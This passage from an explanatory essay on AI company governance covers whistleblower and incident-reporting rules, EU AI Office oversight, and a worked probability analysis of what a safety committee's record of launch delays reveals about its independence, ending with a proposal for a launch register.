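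The law also helps information reach directors. Large developers must give employees who work on safety risks an anonymous way to report a danger. At least once a quarter, developers must share these reports and what they did about them with their officers and directors, except anyone accused of wrongdoing. Quarterly updates are far too slow for a launch five days away, but they limit how long executives can keep a report from directors.

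Companies must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. An inspector could compare the date the state learned of an incident with the date the safety committee did. If the state learned first, information is reaching the committee too slowly, even if its charter is strong.

Europe's main document is the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the EU published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company can use the code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that year, xAI signed only the safety and security part, and Meta refused. Companies that sign the safety part agree to make a person or group at board level, such as a risk committee, responsible for overseeing severe risks, and to provide enough staff and information for the job.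 They also agree to use independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions.

Before releasing such a model, the company normally sends a detailed report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The public gets a summary at most. The AI Office is therefore the nearest thing these companies have to a trusted inspector with legal powers. It can demand documents, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

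The AI Office's reports are mostly about the model, so an official could learn a great deal about its hacking ability and still not know whether the board's committee would win an argument with the chief executive. To find out, the office would have to ask for the committee's papers as well as the test results.

OpenAI also has to report on its mission, because OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a company that has to pursue a stated public benefit as well as profit. Delaware law requires such a company to tell its stockholders at least every two years how it has done so, but doesn't require it to tell anyone else. A public annual mission report from OpenAI would be a good place for the committee's record, including how many launches the committee reviewed and how many it delayed.

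### Counting delays

A safety committee's record of decisions is harder to fake than its charter, and a simple calculation shows how much an outsider could learn from that record. Suppose there are only two kinds of committee. A credible committee delays 20 percent of the launches it reviews, and a captive one, which nearly always does what management wants, delays 2 percent. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes the reviews are independent of each other.

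A credible committee has about an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) of reviewing ten launches and delaying none, while a captive committee has about an 82 percent chance (0.98¹⁰). This record is therefore about 7.6 times as likely under a captive committee. The table compares it with two other records.

| Record | Chance if credible | Chance if captive | The evidence favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delays in 10 reviews | 10.7% | 81.7% | Captive, by 7.6 to 1 |
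| One delay in 10 reviews | 26.8% | 16.7% | Credible, by 1.6 to 1 |
| Two delays in 12 reviews | 28.3% | 2.2% | Credible, by 13 to 1 |

If an observer initially thinks the two kinds of committee are equally likely, ten reviews without a delay would lower their estimate that the committee is credible from 50 percent to about 12 percent. Two delays in twelve reviews would instead raise it from 50 percent to about 93 percent. One delay in ten reviews should hardly change anyone's estimate, although the press would probably cover it.

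The result depends heavily on how often a credible committee would delay a release. If the company's models are usually safe and a credible committee would delay only 5 percent of them, then ten reviews without a delay favor the hypothesis that the committee is captive by less than 1.4 to 1. An outsider therefore needs some idea of how dangerous the models were, and can't get that from the number of delays.

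A count of delays is hard to interpret when the number of reviews is secret. Two delays in twelve reviews are strong evidence for a credible committee. At 25 reviews, the evidence is about even between a credible committee and a captive one. At 30 it favors a captive committee by about 3 to 1, and at 50 by about 170 to 1. Kolter testified that OpenAI's committee had formally requested two delays, but outsiders would also need to know how many models it had considered. A company could raise or lower the number of reviews by deciding whether a minor update counts as a launch.

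A committee's record of delays is weaker evidence of its credibility if managers hold back dangerous models before review. Suppose that 20 of every 100 models are too dangerous to release, and that managers who face a credible committee hold back 15 of them without being told. The committee then sees 85 models, 5 of them dangerous, and delays about 6 percent instead of 20 percent. Suppose also that managers who face a captive committee propose every model, and that it still delays 2 percent. Ten reviews without a delay then favor a captive committee by only 1.5 to 1. Two delays in twelve reviews favor a credible one by about 6 to 1, instead of 13 to 1.

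If managers held back all 20 dangerous models, a credible committee would never need to delay anything. A record without delays would then be slightly more likely under a credible committee than under a captive one, which reverses the original result. An outsider who looked only at delays would rate the committee lower because it had deterred managers from submitting dangerous models.

A captive committee can also claim credit for delays it didn't cause. If engineers already know that a model will be three weeks late, the chief executive loses nothing by letting the committee say it ordered the delay. An inspector would have to check whether the company could otherwise have launched on time, for instance by looking at when it had reserved the computers to run the model and what it had told customers.

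Keeping a register of proposed launches would remedy most of these problems. Managers would enter a model and its intended launch date before the final safety tests begin. The register would then show whether the committee approved the launch, approved it with extra safeguards or delayed it, or whether managers withdrew it. The company could publish the totals once a year, which might upset investors less than announcing each delay as it happened, given how share prices react to notices of late accounts. An inspector would compare the register with the company's internal schedules to check that nothing was missing.

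Outsiders would need a long time to learn much from even an honestly kept register. At four major launches a year, ten reviews take two and a half years, and half the committee may have changed by then. Outsiders who can't wait that long would learn more if an inspector could read the full papers on one launch that managers wanted and a committee member opposed, and see who gave way.
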